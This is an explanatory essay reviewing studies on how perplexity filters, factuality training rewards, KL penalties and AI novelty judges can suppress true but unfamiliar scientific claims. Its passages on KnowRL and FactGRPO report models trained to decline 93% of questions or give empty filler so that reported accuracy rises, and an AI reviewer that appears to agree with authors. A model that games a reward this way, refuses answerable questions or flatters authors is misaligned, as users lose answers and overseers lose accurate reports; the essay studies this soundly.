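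The problem persisted in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters that differ mainly in size. On the "doctor" and "medication" pairs, accuracy rose from 61% for the smallest fully trained model to 93% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. On the "guest" and "medication" pairs, the same two models scored 30% and 28%. In Google's Gemma family, a first-generation model with 2 billion parameters scored 40% on these pairs, while a second-generation model with 9 billion scored 16.8%.

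The experiment covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless object does something that requires a living being. It also measures sentence probability, which may not reveal everything a model has learned. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that patterns in a model's internal activity distinguish categories such as improbable and impossible better than its output probabilities do. A filter based only on perplexity can't use that information.

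In science, the worry is about discoveries that connect two subjects people seldom discuss together. Like the "guest" sentence, such a discovery is possible but joins unrelated words. A language model's fabrication may be more like the "medication" sentence, in which every word suits the topic but the claim can't be true. None of these studies compared real discoveries with fabrications in this way, so how often this happens in science is unknown. But Zhang and Evans found that papers with more surprising abstracts cite more work from outside their own disciplines.

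### Two million papers published after training

Zhang and Evans studied how scientists received surprising papers. They computed the perplexity of more than two million abstracts under five openly available models, using only papers published after each model's training cutoff. For most of the analysis they used four models: two sizes of OLMo, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The models ranked the papers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.93.

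Several of their comparisons use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Comparison | Number of papers | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of papers that scientists named as surprising or unsurprising | 33 and 20 | 0.92–1.31 |
| Perplexity of papers on year-end breakthrough lists and of all papers | 33 and at least 1.36 million | 0.44–0.68 |
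| Perplexity of award-winning and other papers at AI conferences | 127 and 10,639 | 0.20–0.28 |
| Reviewer disagreement over the most and least perplexing fifths of papers | about 1,500 each | 0.03–0.10 |

The effect is large when people name surprising papers and much smaller when they judge quality. The breakthrough lists, one of which is called "Fascinating Findings", fall in between, perhaps because editors choose papers partly for being surprising.

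The effects are weakest in peer review. Zhang and Evans measured reviewers' disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest ratings each conference paper received. The gap averaged 2.22 points for the fifth of papers most perplexing to the smaller OLMo model and 2.12 for the least perplexing fifth. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models.

Average ratings rose with perplexity, but the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.07, so perplexity accounted for at most half a percent (0.07 squared) of the variation in ratings. The link was somewhat clearer among the highest-rated papers. A paper with twice the perplexity of another had 44% to 67% higher odds of a rating in the top 5%.

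Surprising papers were more likely to have unusually short or long journal review times. Among 297,101 papers scored with GPT-2, doubling the perplexity raised the odds of a review in the fastest 1% by 57% and in the slowest 1% by 15%. In the natural and social sciences, papers with higher perplexity also appeared more often in both the most and the least cited journals.

Funders differed more. A paper with twice the perplexity of another had 1.7 to 2.4 times the odds of having been funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, depending on the model. For the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the figure was 0.58 to 0.68. Zhang and Evans take this as a sign that military funders are better at finding unconventional work. But the reported regressions use perplexity as their only predictor, so they don't account for the different subjects that DARPA and the NIH fund. Medical abstracts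 may be more formulaic than engineering ones.

In the arts and humanities, the pattern reversed. Among 74,881 papers, doubling the perplexity cut the odds of publication in the most cited 5% of journals by more than half and multiplied the odds of publication in the least cited 5% by at least 2.4. The relationship between perplexity and journal rank therefore depends on the field, and journal rank does not itself show whether a paper is correct.

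### What a cutoff would discard

The study also shows what would happen if a developer rejected every abstract above some level of surprise. It includes up to 354 retracted papers, which are the nearest thing in the data to known errors. The table gives average perplexities.

| Model | All papers | Breakthrough lists | Retracted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.62 | 18.70 | 15.61 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.58 | 14.31 | 12.70 |
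| Llama-3-8B | 9.19 | 11.79 | 11.99 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 10.42 | 13.30 | 12.06 |

Retracted papers are more surprising than average, so a surprise cutoff would reject a larger share of them than of papers in general. But papers on breakthrough lists are even more surprising under three of the four models, and about as surprising under Llama-3-8B, so the cutoff would probably reject them at least as often as retracted papers. Passing the filter would therefore be either no evidence that a paper is celebrated rather than discredited, or slight evidence that it is discredited.

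Suppose a filter rejects every paper with a perplexity above 12.25 under Llama-3-8B. It would reject about 17.8% of the natural and social science papers, or roughly 318,000 of 1.78 million. If the scores of the 33 breakthrough papers follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Zhang and Evans report, it would also reject about 45% of those. Even if it rejected all 354 retracted papers, they would make up only about one in 900 of the papers it rejected.

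Retractions undercount errors because many wrong papers stay in print, and journals had little time to retract papers published since March 2023. Journals also retract papers for misconduct that has nothing to do with whether the main result is true. The calculation therefore shows how many papers a developer would have to reject to catch a few known bad ones, but not what share of the rejected papers are false.

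Any fixed cutoff would also treat fields unequally. The AI conference papers that won no award had an average perplexity of 12.81 under Llama-3-8B, which is higher than both the average for the breakthrough papers and the cutoff in the example. An ordinary machine learning paper can thus have a higher perplexity than a celebrated discovery in chemistry because of how people in its field write. A developer could set a separate cutoff for each field and model, but the filter would still reject the most surprising work in each field.

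Wording also matters within a field. Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms and found that perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation. They conclude that perplexity captures meaning more than phrasing. That is reasonable for averages over thousands of papers, where such changes largely cancel out. It is less reassuring for a filter that scores one paper at a time, because half a standard deviation is about the gap between breakthrough papers and all papers. An author whose paper is close to the cutoff could get it across by choosing more common words.

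### Why reception can't stand in for truth

Awards, breakthrough lists, ratings and citations record what other scientists thought of a paper, usually before anyone had repeated the work, so they don't show that surprising papers tend to be true. Reviewers differ in how much they value novelty, and they may reward a surprising claim because it would matter if it were right. A false result can win attention for the same reason, and other papers may cite it to dispute it.

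Zhang and Evans mention continental drift and the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, both of which scientists doubted at first. These examples show that a community can reject a true claim, but not how often unfamiliar claims are true, since people remember the doubted ideas that proved correct and forget most of the others. Zhang and Evans also say that surprise alone is not enough to predict success.

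The papers in the study had also been accepted for publication, so editors and referees had removed many false claims before Zhang and Evans computed anything. An AI system's raw output may contain a much larger share of false novel claims, so the study can't provide the starting odds for a filter on that output.

A direct test would need claims whose truth was established separately. Researchers could take findings that independent laboratories later tried to reproduce and compute each one's perplexity under a model trained before the original paper appeared. They could then compare, within each field, how often a perplexity cutoff accepted the findings that held up and those that failed. None of the studies here did this for surprising results.

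### Using surprise to decide what to test

Perplexity can also help people decide which claims to check. Zhang and Evans suggest treating a highly surprising paper as a possible discovery. Researchers would provisionally accept its result and ask which other findings would then become more likely. A laboratory could test those predictions, and the results would not depend on how familiar the original claim sounded.

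Ranking claims this way would have put the sunlight claim ahead of the false one about 5G, while a threshold rejected both. But it would also select some claims for laboratory testing only because they used rare words. When a claim comes with a description of the experiment, a developer could avoid much of this problem by comparing the perplexity of the reported result with that of its reversal, as in BrainBench. The developer would then prioritize results that the model found much less likely than the reversal.

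## Training models to agree with reference texts

A perplexity cutoff filters finished text. Developers can also train a model to stay close to reference texts, which can stop it from writing unfamiliar claims at all.

Developers train models this way because models get a lot wrong. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before they answer. Web searches supported 44.7% and 38.3% of their claims, which was 10 and 13 percentage points lower than for comparable models without that training. The team then designed a training method that later work calls FactGRPO. For each question, it has four steps:

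1. The model writes four answers.
2. A second model splits each answer into claims and checks each one against Google results, as the retrieval filters described earlier do.
3. A program gives each answer a reward based on how many of its claims have support.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Other methods replace the web search in the second step with Wikipedia or with a measure of what the model already knows.

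The FactGRPO reward for a properly formatted answer is

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) defines T as the number of claims in the answer and S as the number that the evidence supports. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. J is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so most of the reward comes from the first term.

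### What one unsupported claim costs

Suppose an answer has ten claims and the search finds support for eight, so its first term is 8/11, or 0.727. The model then adds a claim that is true but that no web page supports. T rises to 11 and S stays at 8, which lowers the term by 0.061 to 8/12, or 0.667. If a page had supported the claim, the term would have risen to 9/12, or 0.75.

In general, one unsupported claim lowers the term by S/((T + 1)(T + 2)). The reduction is the same for a fabrication and a discovery, so the term does not distinguish false novel claims from true ones. If the model's other three answers lack the new claim and score 0.727, the average of all four is 0.712. The answer with the claim scores 0.045 below the average, so training makes it less likely.

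The formula also implies that adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of finding support is greater than S/(1 + T), which is 73% here. A model could therefore be certain of a discovery and still get a higher expected reward by leaving it out, if the discovery's chance of finding support is below that threshold.

The judge could reverse this result, because a response gains 0.1 if the judge prefers it and loses only 0.061 for the unsupported claim. But the judge could also prefer an impressive fabrication.

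An answer whose only claim is a true discovery has a first term of 0, the same as an answer with no claims. Familiar filler scores much higher. Amatya and colleagues trained a model without the judge's term and asked it for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him and listed facts about garden designers, such as that they consider the climate. This answer scored 0.93.

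### Five methods, retrained

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that FactGRPO raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1% across six sets of questions. The average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while the average number of unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. Nobody checked how many of the unsupported claims that disappeared were true.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FactGRPO and four other methods but could not fully reproduce any of them. They also used each method to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on each trained version. The table shows results for about 490 biographies and for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that are easy to answer with a common misconception.

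| Method | Supported claims per biography | Average share of claims supported | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

No method improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims only because its answers shrank to about one word. FactGRPO made a small, statistically significant gain on one combined score after the team removed irrelevant claims, but the gain disappeared when they changed a constant in that score.

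This result shows that a factuality reward can fail to make a model more accurate. It doesn't refute the published results for FactGRPO, because Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

KnowRL shows how such a reward can teach a model to decline most questions. It gives 2 points for an answer that matches a stored one, −1 for an answer that doesn't, and 1 for declining to answer. If an answer has probability p of matching, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores better whenever p is below two thirds. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions, it declined 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because only the questions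 it answered were counted.

The choice of source also mattered more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, the articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web pages supported. A reward based on Wikipedia would therefore have penalized the other three fifths, most of which were probably true. Of these tests, this one comes closest to counting true claims missing from a source, but it could count them only because a larger source, the web, contained them.

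Two members of the team also labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the automatic "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. They judged each claim only by the evidence retrieved for it, without using their own knowledge or searching further. Their check found support that the automatic verifier had overlooked, but they still counted a true claim as unsupported if it was missing from the evidence.

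### Penalizing contradictions instead

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem with a different reward, which gives an answer 1 point if it contradicts none of the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats this reward and one like FactGRPO's as the two representative ways to train for factuality in long answers.

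This rule doesn't penalize the true claim in the earlier example if the documents don't address it, but it wouldn't penalize an invented claim in that case either. If a true claim contradicts the documents, the whole answer scores 0, which is a harsher penalty than FactGRPO's. The rule therefore allows a model to add to accepted knowledge but penalizes it for correcting that knowledge.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and reduced the share of unsupported claims in its long answers, initially 61.9%, by about two fifths. The number of supported claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on a general test of answer quality fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when they instead used a reward based on the share of supported claims.

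But the final test counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved evidence supported it, even though training had not required this. The team also discarded training questions for which it found fewer than three web pages, which would remove many questions about poorly documented subjects. So the results can't show whether the reward preserves true claims that are missing from the sources.

### Filtering by what a model already knows

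Developers can also filter the text they train a model on. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had three models of about 7 billion parameters write biographies, plot summaries and descriptions of medical terms. They split these texts into claims, removed some of the claims with one of two filters, joined the rest into new texts, and trained the models on the new texts.

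The external filter kept claims that the matching Wikipedia article supported. The internal filter used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on Wikipedia text, which they called gold documents. The table shows the share of Mistral-7B's claims about new subjects that Wikipedia supported.

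| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The internal filter did best even though Wikipedia supported less of the text it kept. This may be because training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to state other things it doesn't know. The gains from the internal filter were generally larger for subjects that appear less often in web text, which fits this explanation. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to choose training examples. It measured how familiar each example was to the model by comparing the example's target answer with several answers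 the model wrote itself, and it also found fewer hallucinations.

Along with these gains, Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and the model declined to write 29% of them, compared with 1% before. A filter that kept claims at random raised support to 53.4%, so brevity explains some of the improvement but not all of it.

The internal filter also rejected correct claims. The probe for Llama-2 classified every claim from the Wikipedia biographies as unsupported, although the researchers had labeled them correct. A developer relying on this filter would have had no claims left to train on.

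The internal filter's success doesn't show that a model can recognize true claims that are missing from its sources. The researchers trained the probe on labels from the external filter, so it learned to predict whether Wikipedia would support a claim. They also graded the finished models against Wikipedia. They acknowledge that a model could make correct claims that the articles don't contain, and they leave those claims for future work.

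None of these studies counts true claims that are missing from every source. A developer could count them by withholding some well-established articles from the reference texts before training, then checking whether the model still states facts found only in those articles. If the model dropped those facts as often as falsehoods, the training would not be distinguishing true novel claims from false ones.

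### The price of an unlikely answer

Many of these methods contain another familiarity-based filter. During training, developers compare the model with a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from its reward as the two diverge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this penalty, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that score well only because of errors in the reward.

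The training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all answers of π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

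*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy, meaning the set of answer probabilities that maximizes this quantity. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the derivative must be the same for every answer y with reward r(y):

r(y) − β × [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] = constant

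Dividing by β and rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + another constant

and taking exponentials gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces related results in control theory to 2005 and 2007 and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered them.

The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the reference model's probability as the starting odds and the reward as the evidence. For a rare answer a and a common rival b,

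π(a)/π(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If the reference model gives answer b a million times the probability of answer a, the two become equally likely when exp((r(a) − r(b))/β) equals one million. The rare answer therefore needs a reward advantage of β × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. In the table, the rare answer is assumed to be correct and gets a reward of 1, while the common answer is wrong and gets 0.

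| β | Advantage needed to draw level | Odds of the rare correct answer against the common wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | More than 10⁴⁰⁰ to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | About 485 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | About 1 to 45 |
| 1 | 13.8 | About 1 to 368,000 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, even a perfect score can't make the rare answer as likely as the other if β, the strength of the penalty, is above about 0.072. Chen, Asai and colleagues used much smaller values, 0.001 for their larger model and 0.003 for the smaller one. At those values, the penalty would hardly affect the final balance between the two answers if the reward recognized the correct one.

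A factuality reward may not recognize a discovery. In the FactGRPO example, adding a true but unsupported claim lowered the reward by 0.0606. With the penalty weight β at 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(−60.6), about 5 in 10²⁷. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, so the number shows only which way training pushes the model. Still, weakening the penalty doesn't protect a discovery from a reward that scores it too low.

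The penalty also doesn't distinguish true novel claims from fabricated ones. If the reference model assigns both the same low probability, their relative odds after training depend only on their rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a very small β can also reduce variety, with training collapsing onto ever fewer correct answers, because a model can learn to repeat one correct answer more easily than to produce the full range.

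### Answers that training never samples

The formula describes the best policy, but training may not find it. Training can reward a model only for answers it writes. If the model writes four answers each time it sees a question, a one-in-a-million answer will appear on average once every 250,000 times it sees that question.

Researchers disagree about how much this limits reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. Their experiments mostly use questions that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers and coding problems with tests. The reward then doesn't depend on familiarity, but the probabilities the model assigns to answers still determine which ones it is likely to produce, and only those it produces can be rewarded.

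*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after such training. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

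The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of tries and another on 2%, so it averages 16% with one try and 96% with 128. If training raises the first rate to 90% and cuts the second to 0.01%, the average rises to 45% with one try but falls to 51% with 128.

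Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some rare successes. They examined 25 problems from one school mathematics set that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of tries, and found at least one correct derivation for 24 of them. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new solutions.

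Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that practice on familiar steps can produce new abilities. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. They trained models only on single operations in four unusual algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The product of the step accuracies predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

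The two sides partly disagree about which problems count as unsolvable for the base model. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as unsolvable if the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, a bound they derive from 128 failed tries. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 tries and a 91% chance within 1,000, so Yue and colleagues would say the base model could already solve it.

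The difference matters more for long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 30% of the time would get all of them right about once in 29 billion tries. At 90% per step, it would succeed 12% of the time. Training that improves common steps could therefore let a model reach an answer in a practical number of tries, even if the base model would almost never have produced it. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that training can improve all of them, though Wang and colleagues also found that training sometimes weakened particular skills.

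A curriculum may help models learn correct answers that they don't yet sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a problem when none of its samples are correct, and argues that training needs some outside structure first. A curriculum provides that structure by starting with problems the model sometimes solves and moving on to harder ones.

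Both experiments used problems with known answers, so neither measured discovery directly. In their main mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

### A reward for LatGPT

A program can't grade answers to most open questions, and a developer may have only human texts to train on. LatGPT, the imagined model of 1543 that rejects heliocentrism because it contradicts the Pope, illustrates this problem. If a developer trained it with church texts as the reference, FactGRPO would treat the claim that the Earth moves around the Sun as unsupported. The reward that penalizes contradictions would give the whole answer a score of 0.

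*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* contrasts three answers from LatGPT. In the first, the model thinks heliocentrism is probably right but denies it to avoid angering a clergyman, which is dishonest. In the second, it honestly believes the Pope. In the third, it reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope and that heliocentrism should be judged by its predictions. The essay calls this ability to challenge beliefs absorbed in training "truth-seeking", and notes that a model can't sensibly challenge every belief every time.

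The essay's experiments encouraged such reasoning with a coverage reward, which is the share of the considerations in a human text that the model mentions. If LatGPT mentioned three of the four considerations in a text from 1543, it would score 0.75. Adding that heliocentrism fits the observations better would not change the score, even if LatGPT reached the opposite conclusion from the human writer. Adding a false consideration would not change it either, so the reward removes the penalty on novelty without testing whether the new material is true.

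The experimenters took their questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, a collection of books, and highly cited papers published after the model's training cutoff. They report very large improvements on other subjects and on measures that the training had not targeted. They attribute these improvements to the model's new ability to reason at much greater length. The model also began to write its answers as forecasts with numerical probabilities, although the training did not require this.

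By the experimenters' own reading of the outputs, the trained model thought of more considerations, but its judgments didn't become obviously better. In their wider comparison, training on one measure of truth-seeking failed to improve another, or made it worse, about half the time. One of their measures is for "parroting common wisdom". A model judge scored this and two related faults, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings. The experimenters don't know whether the scores would still match human ratings as well if a model were trained against the judge.

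For questions about future events, they also tested a reward based on the Brier score, which needs no reference text. The score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose accepted opinion gives an event a 1% chance and the model gives it 60%. If the event happens, the model's error is 0.16, while the error from repeating accepted opinion would have been 0.98. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.36 and 0.0001. An unfamiliar forecast can therefore earn a high reward, but only if the outcome supports it.

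Training with the Brier reward improved forecasts on similar questions more than training on example answers did. The experimenters expected it to complement the coverage reward, which seemed to help the model think of considerations, while the Brier reward seemed to help it weigh them. But training with the coverage reward first and the Brier reward second worked poorly, and they recommend choosing one based on the model's intended use.

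## Screening research ideas and papers written with AI

A developer can score a forecast once its date passes, but it may be years before anyone repeats a research paper's experiment. Until then, archives, editors and funders have to decide which papers deserve their time, and AI has made this harder by making papers much quicker to write.

Many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the later batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. In response, Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that, from October 1, 2026, each person may submit two new papers a month and have at most three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves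 its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, writes that the limit has sharpened the debate about how to protect the scientific literature.

The limit applies regardless of what a paper claims, so it is not a familiarity-based filter. An author with five results in one month has to choose two and hold back the rest. This may delay a true result, but not because anyone has judged it false. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers also count toward the limit, and that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record.

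arXiv has another rule that does look at content. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. The evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A moderator can look for the missing paper without deciding whether the author's claim sounds likely. This tests the author's care, though, and leaves open whether the main result is true.

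The essay *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* advises people who believe a chatbot has helped them make a discovery. It argues that far more people have been wrong about this than right, and that most new ideas in science fail anyway. It therefore urges readers to test their idea even if they feel sure of it. This is the argument from low odds again, used here as a reason to test an idea rather than reject it.

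### New, promising or true

Someone screening an idea may want to know whether it is new, promising or true. An idea is new if nobody has proposed it before and promising if it is worth pursuing, but it can be either without being true. The claim that 5G helps COVID-19 spread was new in 2020 but false. A hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true can still be promising if it is cheap to test and success would cure a disease.

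AI judges of research ideas mostly grade novelty. Developers use them to compare systems that generate ideas and, within those systems, to choose which ideas to develop. A judge's bias can therefore determine what an automated research system works on.

### Research questions that look new

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested AI judges on research questions, which can be new or promising but not true or false. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that they used language models to help reconstruct from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two AI judges then scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

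The judges gave GPT-5.5's best question an average of 2.79 for originality and the authors' question 2.03. This comparison favored the models because it used the highest of five scores for them and a single score for the authors. Both judges gave GPT-5.5 the higher score for non-obviousness in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question alone, and in 49.1% when they scored the questions side by side.

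Two experts then compared 50 pairs for non-obviousness without knowing which question came from the model.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, so non-obviousness is partly a matter of taste. Still, both experts tended to prefer the authors' questions, while both AI judges tended to prefer GPT-5.5's. The experts thought that many of the model's questions looked like research gaps but made only a small change to one earlier paper. The authors' questions also set a high standard, since Sinhahajari and colleagues took them from the most cited 10% of papers in each subfield.

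On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the authors' questions averaged 0.61 with the closest single background paper, and the models' questions averaged between 0.55 and 0.60. A score that rewards distance from earlier work would therefore have been wrong here too, ranking the models' questions as more novel even though the experts found the authors' questions less obvious. A familiarity-based filter would have favored the authors' questions.

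### Judges that avoid the ends of the scale

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, compared AI judges with peer reviewers. Their benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They used the reviewers' ratings to give each idea a novelty score from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). They kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed, so the benchmark leaves out the most disputed ideas.

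Seven models read each of the 277 ideas in a test set, along with the titles and abstracts of related papers, and gave it a score with reasons. They mostly gave 3s and 4s. None of them correctly identified any idea that deserved a 1, and GPT-5, the best model overall, also missed every idea that deserved a 5.

GPT-5's macro F1 was 17.2 out of 100, while picking scores at random would get about 18, given how many ideas in the test set have each score. The models' answers were off by 0.93 to 1.04 points on average, while always answering 3 would be off by 0.86. On both measures, a rule that ignores the ideas does slightly better than the best model.

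The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. They included 86% to 90% of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same mismatch in six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and suspected that the models recognized more than their scores showed. They trained a small classifier to predict the reviewers' score from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. With this classifier, nine open models reached a macro F1 of 20 to 25, on average 22% higher than with the best alternative method. Some of that gain may come from learning how ICLR reviewers use the scale. But training the models themselves on the same scores helped less, so the internal activity probably contains information missing from the stated scores.

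A judge that gives nearly every idea a 3 or 4 is a poor filter. Rejecting only the ideas that score 1 removes almost none, while accepting only those that score 5 removes nearly all of them, highly novel and routine alike.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording of the prompt

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI judges an easier task, with ideas from opposite extremes of novelty. The novel ideas came from highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ones came either from poorly rated papers whose originality the reviewers had disputed, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote each idea from only the name of a research area. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 of Claude's ideas with human ones and found the human idea more novel every time.

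In one prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When they removed the mention of reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a model-written idea fell by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Where the verdict changed, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if the labels are unreliable. The format of the ideas mattered less. Rewriting every abstract as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism changed the judges' scores on single ideas by at most 8.2 points.

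AI judges don't always favor model-written ideas. With a prompt that warned against crediting trivial changes, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro F1 of 88.9 at separating novel human ideas from ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a prompt that helped one judge often hurt another, and judges that seemed steady on human-written ideas could become unstable on model-written ones. A developer who has tested a judge only on human papers therefore knows little about how it will treat an AI system's ideas.

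### What an empty search means

Letting a judge search the literature favors the verdict "novel", as Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM*. They collected human and AI reviews of 600 machine learning papers and compared the reviews' claims about novelty with earlier papers in Semantic Scholar, a literature database. A search that finds nothing similar supports a reviewer who calls a paper novel, but supporting a reviewer who says it is not novel requires finding the particular earlier paper with the same idea.

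All reviewers, human and AI, supported judgments of "novel" better than judgments of "not novel". An AI reviewer named SEA scored highest for well-supported judgments of novelty, and it called the work novel in 83% of those judgments, compared with 62% for human reviews. Phan and colleagues think its high score partly reflects a tendency to agree with authors.

Truth filters such as FActScore and FactGRPO instead count an empty search against the claim. An automated research system that required support in the literature for each claim and novelty for the paper as a whole could accept a new combination of known facts, but it would reject any single claim that was new.

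An empty search is stronger evidence that an idea is new when the search finds more of the earlier work. The search in PRISM found only 34% of the earlier works that reviewers had cited. Suppose a search has the same 34% chance of finding the paper that anticipated an idea, and that 50 out of 100 ideas are not new. It will find a match for 17 of those 50 and nothing for the other 83 ideas, of which 50 are new. An empty result therefore raises the chance that an idea is new from 50% to only 60%. A search that found 90% of the earlier papers would raise it to 91%.

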